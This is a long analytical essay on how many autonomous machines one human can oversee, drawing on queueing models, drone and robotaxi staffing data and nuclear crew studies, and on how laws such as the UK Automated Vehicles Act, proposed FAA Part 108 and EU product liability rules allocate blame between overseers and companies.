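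The model assumes that requests arrive independently, that most are short and a few are long, and that one overseer takes them in order, notices each one immediately and never tires. It also assumes that systems keep making requests at the same rate while earlier ones wait. This last assumption suits a bank, where customers keep applying for loans however busy the loan officer is. It suits drones less well, because a drone that hovers until somebody helps it makes no new requests. If waiting systems make no further requests, the chance of waiting over two minutes falls to about 8% with five systems and 27% with nine, so it still more than triples as the number of systems rises from five to nine.

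How long a system can acceptably wait for help depends on what happens while it waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The estimate is based on measurements of a single robot, and it does not limit how many alerts could arrive at once. But a robot that needs help can pause while the others continue, so a queue does little more than delay the work.

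A drone that is descending wrongly can't pause in the same way. If the supervisor has only four seconds to respond, she has to be free when the alert arrives. In the model, a supervisor who is busy half the time will still be busy with something else four seconds after nearly half of the alerts. Giving her less to oversee reduces that proportion but doesn't lengthen the warning.

### What happened when people supervised several machines

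Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four military drones that flew themselves. Participants had to change routes and schedules when something unexpected happened, seven times in a quiet half-hour and thirteen times in a busy one.

The drones spent most of their waiting time idle because participants had not noticed that the drones needed help. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. They made up 63% of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Counting them reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

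Even the most automated version reduced it by 36%. In that version, the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant objected within thirty seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and did not manage even four of them effectively. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative. Still, the time lost to unnoticed problems is a serious reason for caution about the queueing model, which assumes that the overseer notices everything.

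Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table above, that workload corresponds to seven systems, with 38% of requests waiting over two minutes. Keeping an overseer busy less than 70% of the time may protect her performance, but it doesn't ensure she reaches each system in time.

Other experiments have found very different capacities. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 for one that could. On those figures, one person could not fully manage even two of the simpler robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots in a search task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier results of eight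 to twelve robots and notes that commanding a whole group at once can raise the number further, though a mistaken command would then affect every robot in the group.

Some of this variation comes from the length of each interaction. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, allowed about 5 seconds to launch a recharged drone, 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, and 51 seconds to plan a new route. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Depending on the mix of tasks, this implies a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones, without allowing for waiting.

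Supervising more machines at once can also save time but worsen results. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they worked among cluttered objects. Twenty tasks could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one by one, but only 25 minutes in groups of four. When guided in groups, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. A warehouse might accept that trade-off, but a company flying drones over pavements should first find out what the additional failures would be.

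### Limits for drones, robotaxis and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids anyone to fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at the same time (*Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, 2021). The FAA can waive this rule, but applicants have to explain how they will keep the operation safe (*Part 107 Waivers*).

These waivers have become broader. Earlier ones covered one type of aircraft in one place. AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019) describes one that let customers of AiRXOS, a GE Aviation company, fly several small drones of any type across the country if they met an FAA-approved checklist of aircraft and location criteria. The one-drone rule therefore works more as a default than as a fixed limit, and whoever wants to exceed it must justify doing so. The company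 in the drone example would need such permission before one supervisor could take charge of twelve drones.

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) limit each remote safety officer to three fully autonomous taxis, by requiring a ratio of officers to vehicles of "no less than 1:3". These taxis may use remote officers only in designated areas and with the city's approval. Most autonomous passenger vehicles must have a safety officer on board. Officers must also be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency.

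Companies now report much larger spans. *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the robotaxi company Pony.ai went from one remote safety officer for every 20 vehicles to one for every 30. *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), in the Swedish electronics publication Elektroniktidningen, reports that Pony.ai's competitor WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. It is unclear how Pony.ai's ratio fits with the ministry's, because the guidelines are a trial version and a company's overall figure doesn't show what each city has allowed. Still, a tenfold difference suggests the official number has had limited influence on practice.

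Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in the United States, or one agent for every 43 cars. Some of those cars are off the road at any given time. The agents answer requests from any car in the fleet rather than watching particular cars, and the car decides whether to follow their advice. The 43 cars per agent are therefore not a span of control in the same sense as the drone supervisor's twelve.

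Sharing requests in this way reduces waiting considerably. In the queueing model, when one overseer handled nine systems, a request had a 74% chance of waiting over two minutes. If ten overseers share requests from ninety systems, the chance falls to about 9%, because a request waits only if all ten are occupied. Each overseer is still just as busy as before. The disadvantage is that the overseer who answers may know nothing about what the car was doing a minute earlier.

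Waymo's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much attention each trip can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips, so each trip can get at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average. This may be plenty if most trips need no help, but outsiders can't tell how many do. Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies responded to questions about remote assistance from US Senator Edward Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene. In its letter, Waymo also treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. The report found no federal standards for remote assistance.

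The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further towards using experiments to set how much one person oversees. Its general rule sets a minimum number of licensed operators for a given number of reactors, but doesn't cover running more than two from a single control room. The company NuScale wanted to run up to twelve small reactors from one room, so it had to justify its own crew size. It tested crews in demanding simulator scenarios and assessed their performance and workload. The commission accepted six operators for twelve reactors, and later three after further tests.

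Four reactors per operator is a higher ratio than one drone per pilot, but NuScale's reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operator action, so a delayed response matters less. One industry shouldn't copy another's ratio without also adopting the safeguards that made it acceptable.

### Fixed caps and tested caps

A fixed cap is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the vehicles assigned to each person, and a company can't use a favourable average to hide an overloaded overseer. It also protects people before anyone has good evidence about a new system.

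But one cap can't fit every system or stay right for long. Motional, another of the companies that wrote to Markey, says that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. When software takes over a common kind of request, people may get fewer but harder requests. A cap based on the old mix of requests could then be too strict or too loose.

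To find a cap, the drone company could repeat its simulator test with four, eight and twelve drones and choose the largest number at which supervisors still prevent the required share of each failure. The test should include quiet shifts and bursts of simultaneous alerts. The company should then set the working limit somewhat below that number, since staff fall ill and real failures are messier than planned ones.

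Testing is slower than counting vehicles and easier to manipulate. Combining the two kinds of cap avoids much of the delay and manipulation. The regulator sets a low default cap, and the company may exceed it only with test results that an outside examiner has checked. That permission lapses when the software or the duties change, as the signed statement of limits does. The FAA's waivers and NuScale's staffing tests each include parts of this arrangement.

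A cap on the number of systems also doesn't account for changes in how much work each one creates. If ten systems each make six requests an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer, they fill an overseer's whole hour. An update that halves the number of requests would free half her time. If a storm doubles it instead, she can answer only half of them, even though her company is complying with the cap.

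A limit on requests or decisions per hour matches the workload more closely and also suits jobs without vehicles. A loan officer who decides 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, whether they come from one AI system or five. Similarly, a person who approves the actions of AI agents can face a long queue from a single agent. But some decisions take longer than others. In FleetScape's figures, planning a route took ten times as long as launching a drone, so limiting the expected minutes of work is better than limiting the number of requests.

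Employers can also meet an hourly cap by hurrying people. Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long they take to connect and resolve a request. These measures are reasonable, but an agent who fears a poor score for slowness has reason to approve the car's proposal without examining it. A minimum time for difficult decisions, or at least a rule against penalising people for taking that time, would reduce the pressure.

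Counting requests also misses systems that fail silently, because they make none. Whether an overseer notices such a failure depends on how many systems she is watching, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment unnoticed problems caused the longest delays. A role that includes watching for silent failures therefore needs a cap on the number of systems as well as on workload. If the job is only to answer requests, the workload cap may be enough, provided the company does not later blame the overseer for failures she was not asked to watch for.

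In its letter to Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox describes a limit that adjusts during the shift. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option matters most, because it lets the company reduce the work when no more staff are available. The letter shows that such a control is practicable, but it doesn't give the threshold at which Zoox acts, so readers can't judge whether the control is strict enough.

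A tested cap also helps decide what an overseer should answer for. If tests show that attentive supervisors reliably handle eight drones, and the supervisor misses a two-minute battery warning while watching eight, her employer may fairly ask her why. If the employer had assigned her sixteen, it should first have to explain why it exceeded the cap.

### Cost, boredom and simultaneous failures

Companies can object that strict caps would make their services unaffordable. If an overseer costs $30 an hour, for example, oversight costs $10 per car per hour when that person handles three cars and $1 when they handle thirty. A cap of three could therefore determine whether a robotaxi service survives. 虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai broke even per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen partly by assigning more cars to each overseer, alongside a 70% cut in the cost of its self-driving equipment.

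By the same arithmetic, the objection is weaker at higher ratios. Raising the ratio from thirty cars per person to forty saves only another 25 cents per car per hour. That adds up across thousands of cars, but it is a small saving in exchange for longer waits and less attention. Companies can also save money without pushing each person closer to her limit, by sharing requests among staff or making the cars request help less often.

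A low cap can make an overseer less attentive if it leaves her with nothing to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness of a situation through boredom as well as overload. The operator in Tempe was overseeing only one car, and she watched television. Reducing a span from twelve to two therefore does not necessarily make oversight safer, and a test that covers only busy periods would not detect inattention caused by boredom.

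Adding machines just to keep the overseer occupied is risky, because they may all need her at once. The company can instead rotate people between tasks, use seeded errors, or change the job from constant watching to answering requests. It also has to limit time on duty. May Mobility gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora assigns twelve-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The letters don't show which arrangement keeps people more alert, but a two-hour test of how many machines one person can oversee gives a company little evidence about how well that person will do in the eleventh hour of a shift.

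Simultaneous failures are harder to deal with because caps are usually based on average workloads. Machines that share software, maps, a network or the weather can fail together. CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan on 1 April, trapping passengers inside. If five remote assistants had to help 100 stopped cars at three minutes each, the last passengers would wait almost an hour for help, even though the assistants' average workload over the month might look light.

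Waymo had a version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars could handle dark traffic lights, but they asked for confirmation more often than usual. Staff couldn't answer all the requests promptly, so a backlog formed and some responses came late.

No affordable limit on how many machines one person oversees would leave enough people free for every such event. It is better protection if each machine can reach a safe state without help. Aurora says that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Most requests then have no deadline, but a hundred stopped cars can still block ambulances and trap passengers. Companies should therefore test how they handle the largest plausible burst of requests, keep extra staff on call, and limit how many machines can be in service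 when conditions make many of them likely to fail at once. At Überlingen, a single delayed flight drew a controller's attention away from two aircraft on a collision course.

Some developers would reply that their systems are now safe enough to need very little attention. Waymo says that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. If the company's own comparison is roughly right, a cap that kept many of these cars off the road could cause more injuries than it prevented. Fan-out supports the same conclusion, since one person can oversee many more systems when each can run alone for much longer.

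That is a good argument against requiring one person for every three cars regardless of what the cars can do, but an agent overseeing 43 cars is still not an effective safeguard against sudden crashes. Waymo accepts this, saying in its letter that real-time collision avoidance is the car's task and that remote assistance is not meant for it. The company should therefore not hold agents accountable for real-time collision avoidance.

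Remote staff can still cause harm within those narrower duties. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Better driving software reduces the number of requests but doesn't guarantee that the car will reject a bad answer. Before relaxing a cap on the ground that a system needs little attention, regulators should therefore require the company to disclose how often its cars ask for help, how long they wait for it, how busy the staff are and how often their advice is wrong.

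## Moving liability to those who design the role

A company that doubles the number of drones each supervisor watches saves money on wages. If a drone then injures a pedestrian and only the supervisor is held responsible, the company keeps the savings and has little reason to change the role. Lawmakers can change that incentive by making the role's designer liable. The legal options differ in who pays, what a victim or prosecutor must prove, and what the overseer is still responsible for.

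### The UK's immunity for people who are not driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for a person in a vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence that arises from how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading, for example, she has not committed the offence. The immunity can also apply after she takes over. If the car hands back control while it is drifting into another lane, she commits no offence as a result of the drift, as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

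The Act largely follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The Commissions argued that somebody who isn't driving should not be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, and that people find it hard to monitor a machine passively. They also wanted regulators to treat driving errors as safety problems to learn from, with less emphasis on finding an individual to punish.

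The immunity applies only to vehicles that don't need watching, so it does not excuse people who watch a machine badly. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that relies on an attentive human does not meet this definition, and its driver keeps all of a driver's liabilities. The test operator in Tempe would have had no immunity under this law, and neither would somebody using a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot.

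A transition demand can end the immunity. This alert tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set time, called the transition period. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges the government to write requirements for these alerts, as far as reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, including a disabled person, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. The car must then alert her again and deal safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken control.

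These requirements cover most of the prevention chain, and the last one covers the case where the person still fails. But the Act sets no minimum number of seconds. Judging by the handover research Wagner cites, a ten-second period could make a user-in-charge liable again before she can drive properly.

Once the period has ended, she can again be guilty of driving offences, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding. Suppose she misses the demand because she is wearing headphones. If the car is supposed to slow to a stop but instead swerves into a cyclist, she keeps her immunity. If she grabs the wheel after the period has ended and steers into the cyclist herself, she may have committed an offence.

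A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. If she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will be in the car's records. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share this information but does not oblige it to, so a driver's immunity could depend on data that she can't get.

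She also remains responsible for what she does control. The immunity doesn't cover her own fitness to drive, unpaid tolls, where the car is parked after she walks away, or deliberate tampering that lets the feature run where it isn't authorised. She commits an offence if she switches the feature on when it would be obvious to a competent user that the car's condition makes it dangerous.

### What the company answers for

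Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe enough to qualify. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation without proving that the entity was careless. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, a guide by the law firm Ashfords, lists compliance notices, redress notices and fines among the other sanctions.

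Victims can get compensation without waiting for any of this. The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* that an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes insurers responsible for compensating them. A victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anybody was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

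The 2024 Act provides prison sentences mainly for dishonesty about safety and for unlicensed operation. Giving the government false safety information, or failing to supply information it requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to fourteen years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Anyone who runs a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight can go to prison for life if it causes a death.

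Some of these penalties can fall on individuals inside the company. A senior manager who agrees to a safety-information offence is guilty of it too. So is a "nominated individual", whom the company may have to name as responsible for the information, unless she proves she took all reasonable precautions. She has to consent to the nomination, but Part 1 doesn't itself require the company to give her authority over the engineers who produce the data. Unless the detailed rules require this, a company could nominate someone junior and create a new moral crumple zone in its compliance office.

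Remote overseers are in a weaker legal position than users-in-charge. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator's staff may do that work from a control room, but the user-in-charge's immunity covers only people inside the vehicle. The Act makes the operator answerable to the regulator for remote oversight but does not specify how far its employees are protected.

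No court has had to resolve these questions. The official text of May 2026 marked Part 1 as not yet in force, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles.

### Long-range drones in the United States

The FAA has proposed a similar shift of responsibility for drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the proposed rules, known as Part 108, would move the burden of compliance from individual pilots to the operating company. Pilots would no longer need a traditional certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company would also have to keep detailed records and ensure that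 staff are qualified and fit for duty.

DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as reasoning that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safe flight. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, companies flying larger, faster or more numerous drones would need an operating certificate and would have to fill two positions. A flight coordinator would directly oversee the aircraft, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including staff training and compliance with the aircraft's operating limits.

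The supervisor of the twelve drones would probably be a flight coordinator, so somebody above her would have a duty to know that bad descents give only four seconds' warning. However, the proposal also places that duty on an individual, the operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes wording that makes the operations supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of every drone. If the company's directors refuse to fund more staff, the operations supervisor may have little ability to use that authority.

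Part 108 also concerns compliance with aviation rules, not compensation. An injured pedestrian would still have to sue under ordinary law, though a breach of the rules could help her case. Part 108 was not yet law when Ryan (2026) reported on it on 3 December 2026 in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had published the proposal in August 2025, and the final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026. The statutory deadline was 7 December.

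### Employers, manufacturers and AI-specific laws

Two older doctrines can also move liability away from the overseer. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, and where it is strict, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Legislators have also passed or tried to pass rules specifically for AI.

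| Legal route | Who pays or faces sanctions | What has to be proved | What the overseer still answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Insurer pays; regulator sanctions the authorised company | That the vehicle caused the accident, or committed an infraction | Offences after a valid transition demand runs out; her own fitness and misuse |
| US Part 108 (proposed) | Operating company answers to the FAA | Breach of the rules | Her own conduct, under ordinary law |
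| Vicarious liability | Employer | That the employee committed a wrong at work | Her own negligence; the victim can usually sue her too |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including a software developer | Defect, damage and a causal link, with some presumptions | Nothing under the directive; national negligence law still applies |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Fault; courts would have presumed some causal links | Her own fault, under national law |
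| California's AB 316 | Whoever existing law makes liable | Whatever existing law requires | Her share of fault, which a defendant can still raise |

Vicarious liability protects the overseer's finances better than her reputation. A victim who relies on it normally has to prove that the employee was negligent, so the pedestrian's lawyer has a reason to describe the drone supervisor as careless. If the supervisor convinces the court that nobody could have responded in four seconds, she was not negligent, and her employer is not vicariously liable. The pedestrian then has to prove that the company was negligent in how it designed the role, which is harder without the company's internal records.

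Where the employee was negligent, adding her fault to her employer's can make a large difference to what the employer owes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a study of how American law divides liability for AI harms, cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64% was above the state's 60% threshold, the employer became liable for all of the victim's damages.

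The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts must presume a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the victim shows that the link is likely. The developer can rebut this presumption. Under the directive, a developer can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing out that a third party, such as an overseer, contributed to the harm.

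A stop button that works too slowly could count as a defect, but an understaffed control room isn't part of the product. The directive therefore covers the developer's part of the oversight role and mostly leaves out the deployer's. It applies to injury and property damage but not to purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected.

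The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. If a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, the court would have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the harmful output. The court would also have presumed that a deployer had broken its duty of care if the deployer ignored an order to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, leaving victims' claims to each country's negligence law.

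California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame other people, so a company that can no longer blame the system may have more reason to blame the person overseeing it. Nguyen and colleagues report that a more specific Colorado law, which takes effect in January 2027, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in some discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

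### Stating what the human is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should achieve. Lawmakers notice that machines are bad at something, assume a human will make up for it, and overlook the problems that arise when humans and machines work together. The professors want lawmakers to identify the human's function and regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it.

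They distinguish several functions that need different conditions. A person who corrects errors needs time, information and the power to overrule the system. A person who provides resilience keeps things going when the system breaks down, as Waymo's remote staff do when a car signals for help. Someone with a dignitary function, such as hearing a rejected applicant's objections, needs time to listen but doesn't have to predict loan repayment better than the algorithm. A person can also serve to slow a process down. Htin suggests that judges could record their reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score, so that the score doesn't anchor their judgment.

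Accountability is the function that needs the most care. Here, a person is in the loop so that somebody answers for the result. If she has no other function, lawmakers have deliberately created a nominal overseer. Htin similarly argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their legal duty.

Naming the function would help a court decide what, if anything, an overseer failed to do. The bank employee who explains loan refusals should answer for explaining them accurately, not for errors that only the model's developer could detect. But after an accident, a company could choose whichever function suits its defence, so it should have to name the function in advance, in the same signed statement that sets out the overseer's limits. If it says she is there to comfort passengers, it can't later count her as a safeguard against collisions.

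### A presumption about the overseer's capacity

Lawmakers could go further and require a deployer that blames its overseer to produce evidence, dating from before the harm, that a competent and attentive person could probably have prevented that kind of failure under the conditions of that shift. Without this evidence, the court would presume that the overseer could not have prevented the failure, and the deployer could not blame the overseer to avoid or reduce its liability.

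"Probably" can mean more than 50%, because civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. In the earlier prevention-chain example, the overseer had a 24% chance of preventing a failure. If attentive people do no better than that, the harm would probably have happened whatever she did. A company needs a rate much higher than 50% before it relies on her as a safeguard. A 60% rate might therefore allow the company to raise her conduct in court, but it might also suggest that the company's safety plan was inadequate.

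The drone company could not use the defence for bad descents, because supervisors in its own test prevented 0 out of 40. It could argue that this supervisor should have acted on a failing battery, because supervisors in the test prevented 29 out of 29. It would also have to show that she was watching no more drones than they were and that the alert reached her on time. The court would still need the logs to decide what happened that day, because the test only shows what people can usually do.

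An employer usually pays for its employees' negligence anyway, so the presumption would matter most in other situations. The overseer may be a contractor, or a customer supervising his own car. An insurer may argue that human reviewers made every decision, as UnitedHealth does. A company may want to show a regulator that it took all reasonable precautions, or to recover the damages from the overseer. The presumption should apply in all these cases, and also when a developer blames the deployer's overseer. The developer would then have to show that its alerts and controls gave her enough time to intervene.

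The presumption alone would not make a deployer liable, because the victim would still need a legal basis for the claim. Htin proposes a stronger version for developers. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. Texas already protects some developers who follow that standard. Such a standard gives companies clear guidance, but a developer could follow every step and still build a system that alerts its overseer too late. The evidence for blaming an overseer should therefore come from a test of people doing the job.

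The rule would keep a company from gaining by avoiding tests. At present, a bad test result may hurt it in court, while having no result may not. Under the presumption, either a bad result or no result would prevent the company from blaming the overseer, but only testing would also help it prevent accidents. The overseer would still have to explain herself if the company met its burden by showing that she had two minutes, a working command and a manageable number of drones.

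### The case for charging the role designer, and the objections

Role designers usually control more of the risk than overseers do. The operator in Tempe, for example, could not have ordered any of the safety changes that Uber made after the crash. Companies also have more money than their staff, and they can insure against accidents and spread the cost among customers.

The effect on incentives can be shown with the formula that American courts often associate with Judge Learned Hand. Somebody is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

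B < P × L

Suppose software that makes the drones hover automatically costs $40,000 a year, and without it there is a 2% chance each year of an accident causing a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so the company ought to buy the software. But if juries would assign two thirds of the fault to the supervisor, and the company had to pay only its own third, its expected cost would be $20,000, and it would save money by leaving the drones without the software. If the company has to pay the whole amount, buying the software is cheaper.

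This calculation predicts how a company that minimises its costs would behave, and actual companies may not respond so precisely. Insurance weakens the incentive if every company pays the same premium. Htin expects insurers to charge companies less if they have effective safety measures. That would restore the incentive, but insurers could do this for oversight roles only if they had reliable test results to compare.

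Liability should be divided between developers and deployers according to what each controls. Developers can object that they don't know how their customers staff a control room. A firm that sells drone software to fifty companies can't check whether one of them has given a supervisor twice the recommended number of aircraft. Deployers can object that they can't inspect the model. The developer should therefore answer for how early alerts arrive, whether commands work and whether it disclosed the system's known limits, and the deployer for workload, shifts, training and the threat of discipline. The deployer can run a simulator test or plant errors without understanding the model's internal workings.

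Htin also relies on the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin thinks this usually favours holding developers liable, since building one interpretable system costs less than having every customer make up for an opaque one. That may be right for a misleading display, but only the deployer can cheaply stop giving one person two people's work. When a safeguard depends on both developer and deployer, a court should be able to hold both liable. Otherwise, the victim may go uncompensated.

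Higher costs could also discourage useful oversight. A company might remove the drone supervisor to avoid proving what she can do, and lose the person who prevents battery failures. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making a company without an overseer at least as liable as one whose overseer can't act. The presumption costs nothing to a small clinic that never blames its staff. Strict liability would be a heavier burden. Htin argues that it would act as a tax on innovation, could harm open-source developers and fits badly with systems that change after release. Htin therefore prefers negligence, with a continuing duty to monitor systems and fix known faults.

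Contracts may undo some of this shift in liability by passing the cost back. A developer can require a deployer to reimburse it, and a deployer can require the same of a freelance overseer. Even without a reimbursement clause, the House of Lords in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957) allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had negligently injured his father at work. The employer's insurer had brought the case in the employer's name. Companies of similar size can reasonably bargain over who bears a loss, because each can charge for the risk. An individual overseer usually can't, so the law should invalidate terms that make her pay for failures she could not have prevented.

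### Whether juries could undo a reform

Civil juries in the United States often decide how much fault each party bears, and they could shift blame back to the people a reform was meant to protect. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 American mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed a generative AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. Each juror judged two of four cases in which the AI had contributed to a harm: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data.

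In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed an attention check gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. If they had seen the AI as the company's responsibility, they would have added its whole share to the company's.

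Some of this is rescaling, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage even if their proportions stay the same. Even after allowing for that, the victim or the user received extra fault in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. One participant originally gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though the three remaining parties had another 15% to divide among them.

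The last phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings when they know the financial consequences. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages she is entitled to from any defendant who is even 1% at fault. Other versions of these rules take effect at 50% or 51%. Participants learned the rules and watched a calculator convert their fault percentages into dollars.

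Few participants moved a party across a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 judgments under these rules, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without a threshold. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had promised to keep the data safe, though the story mentioned no such promise.

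Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to exploit a new rule, and propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim when blame moves from the AI to a user with no money, because she could collect from the company, but not when blame moves to the victim herself, because that reduces what she is entitled to.

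The participants worked alone online, whereas real jurors deliberate together. In some conditions, few participants had started close enough to a threshold for a small adjustment to matter. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's (2012) analysis of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where this would bar compensation. That comparison can't establish the cause, but it suggests that jurors sometimes do take the consequences into account.

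None of the cases included an overseer. The closest equivalent is the user, who has no duty to monitor the AI. The results still point to a risk for the proposed presumption. If a judge tells jurors to disregard the supervisor's failure, they may shift some of the supervisor's share of the blame to the pedestrian instead of the company, for instance because the pedestrian was looking at her phone when the drone came down.

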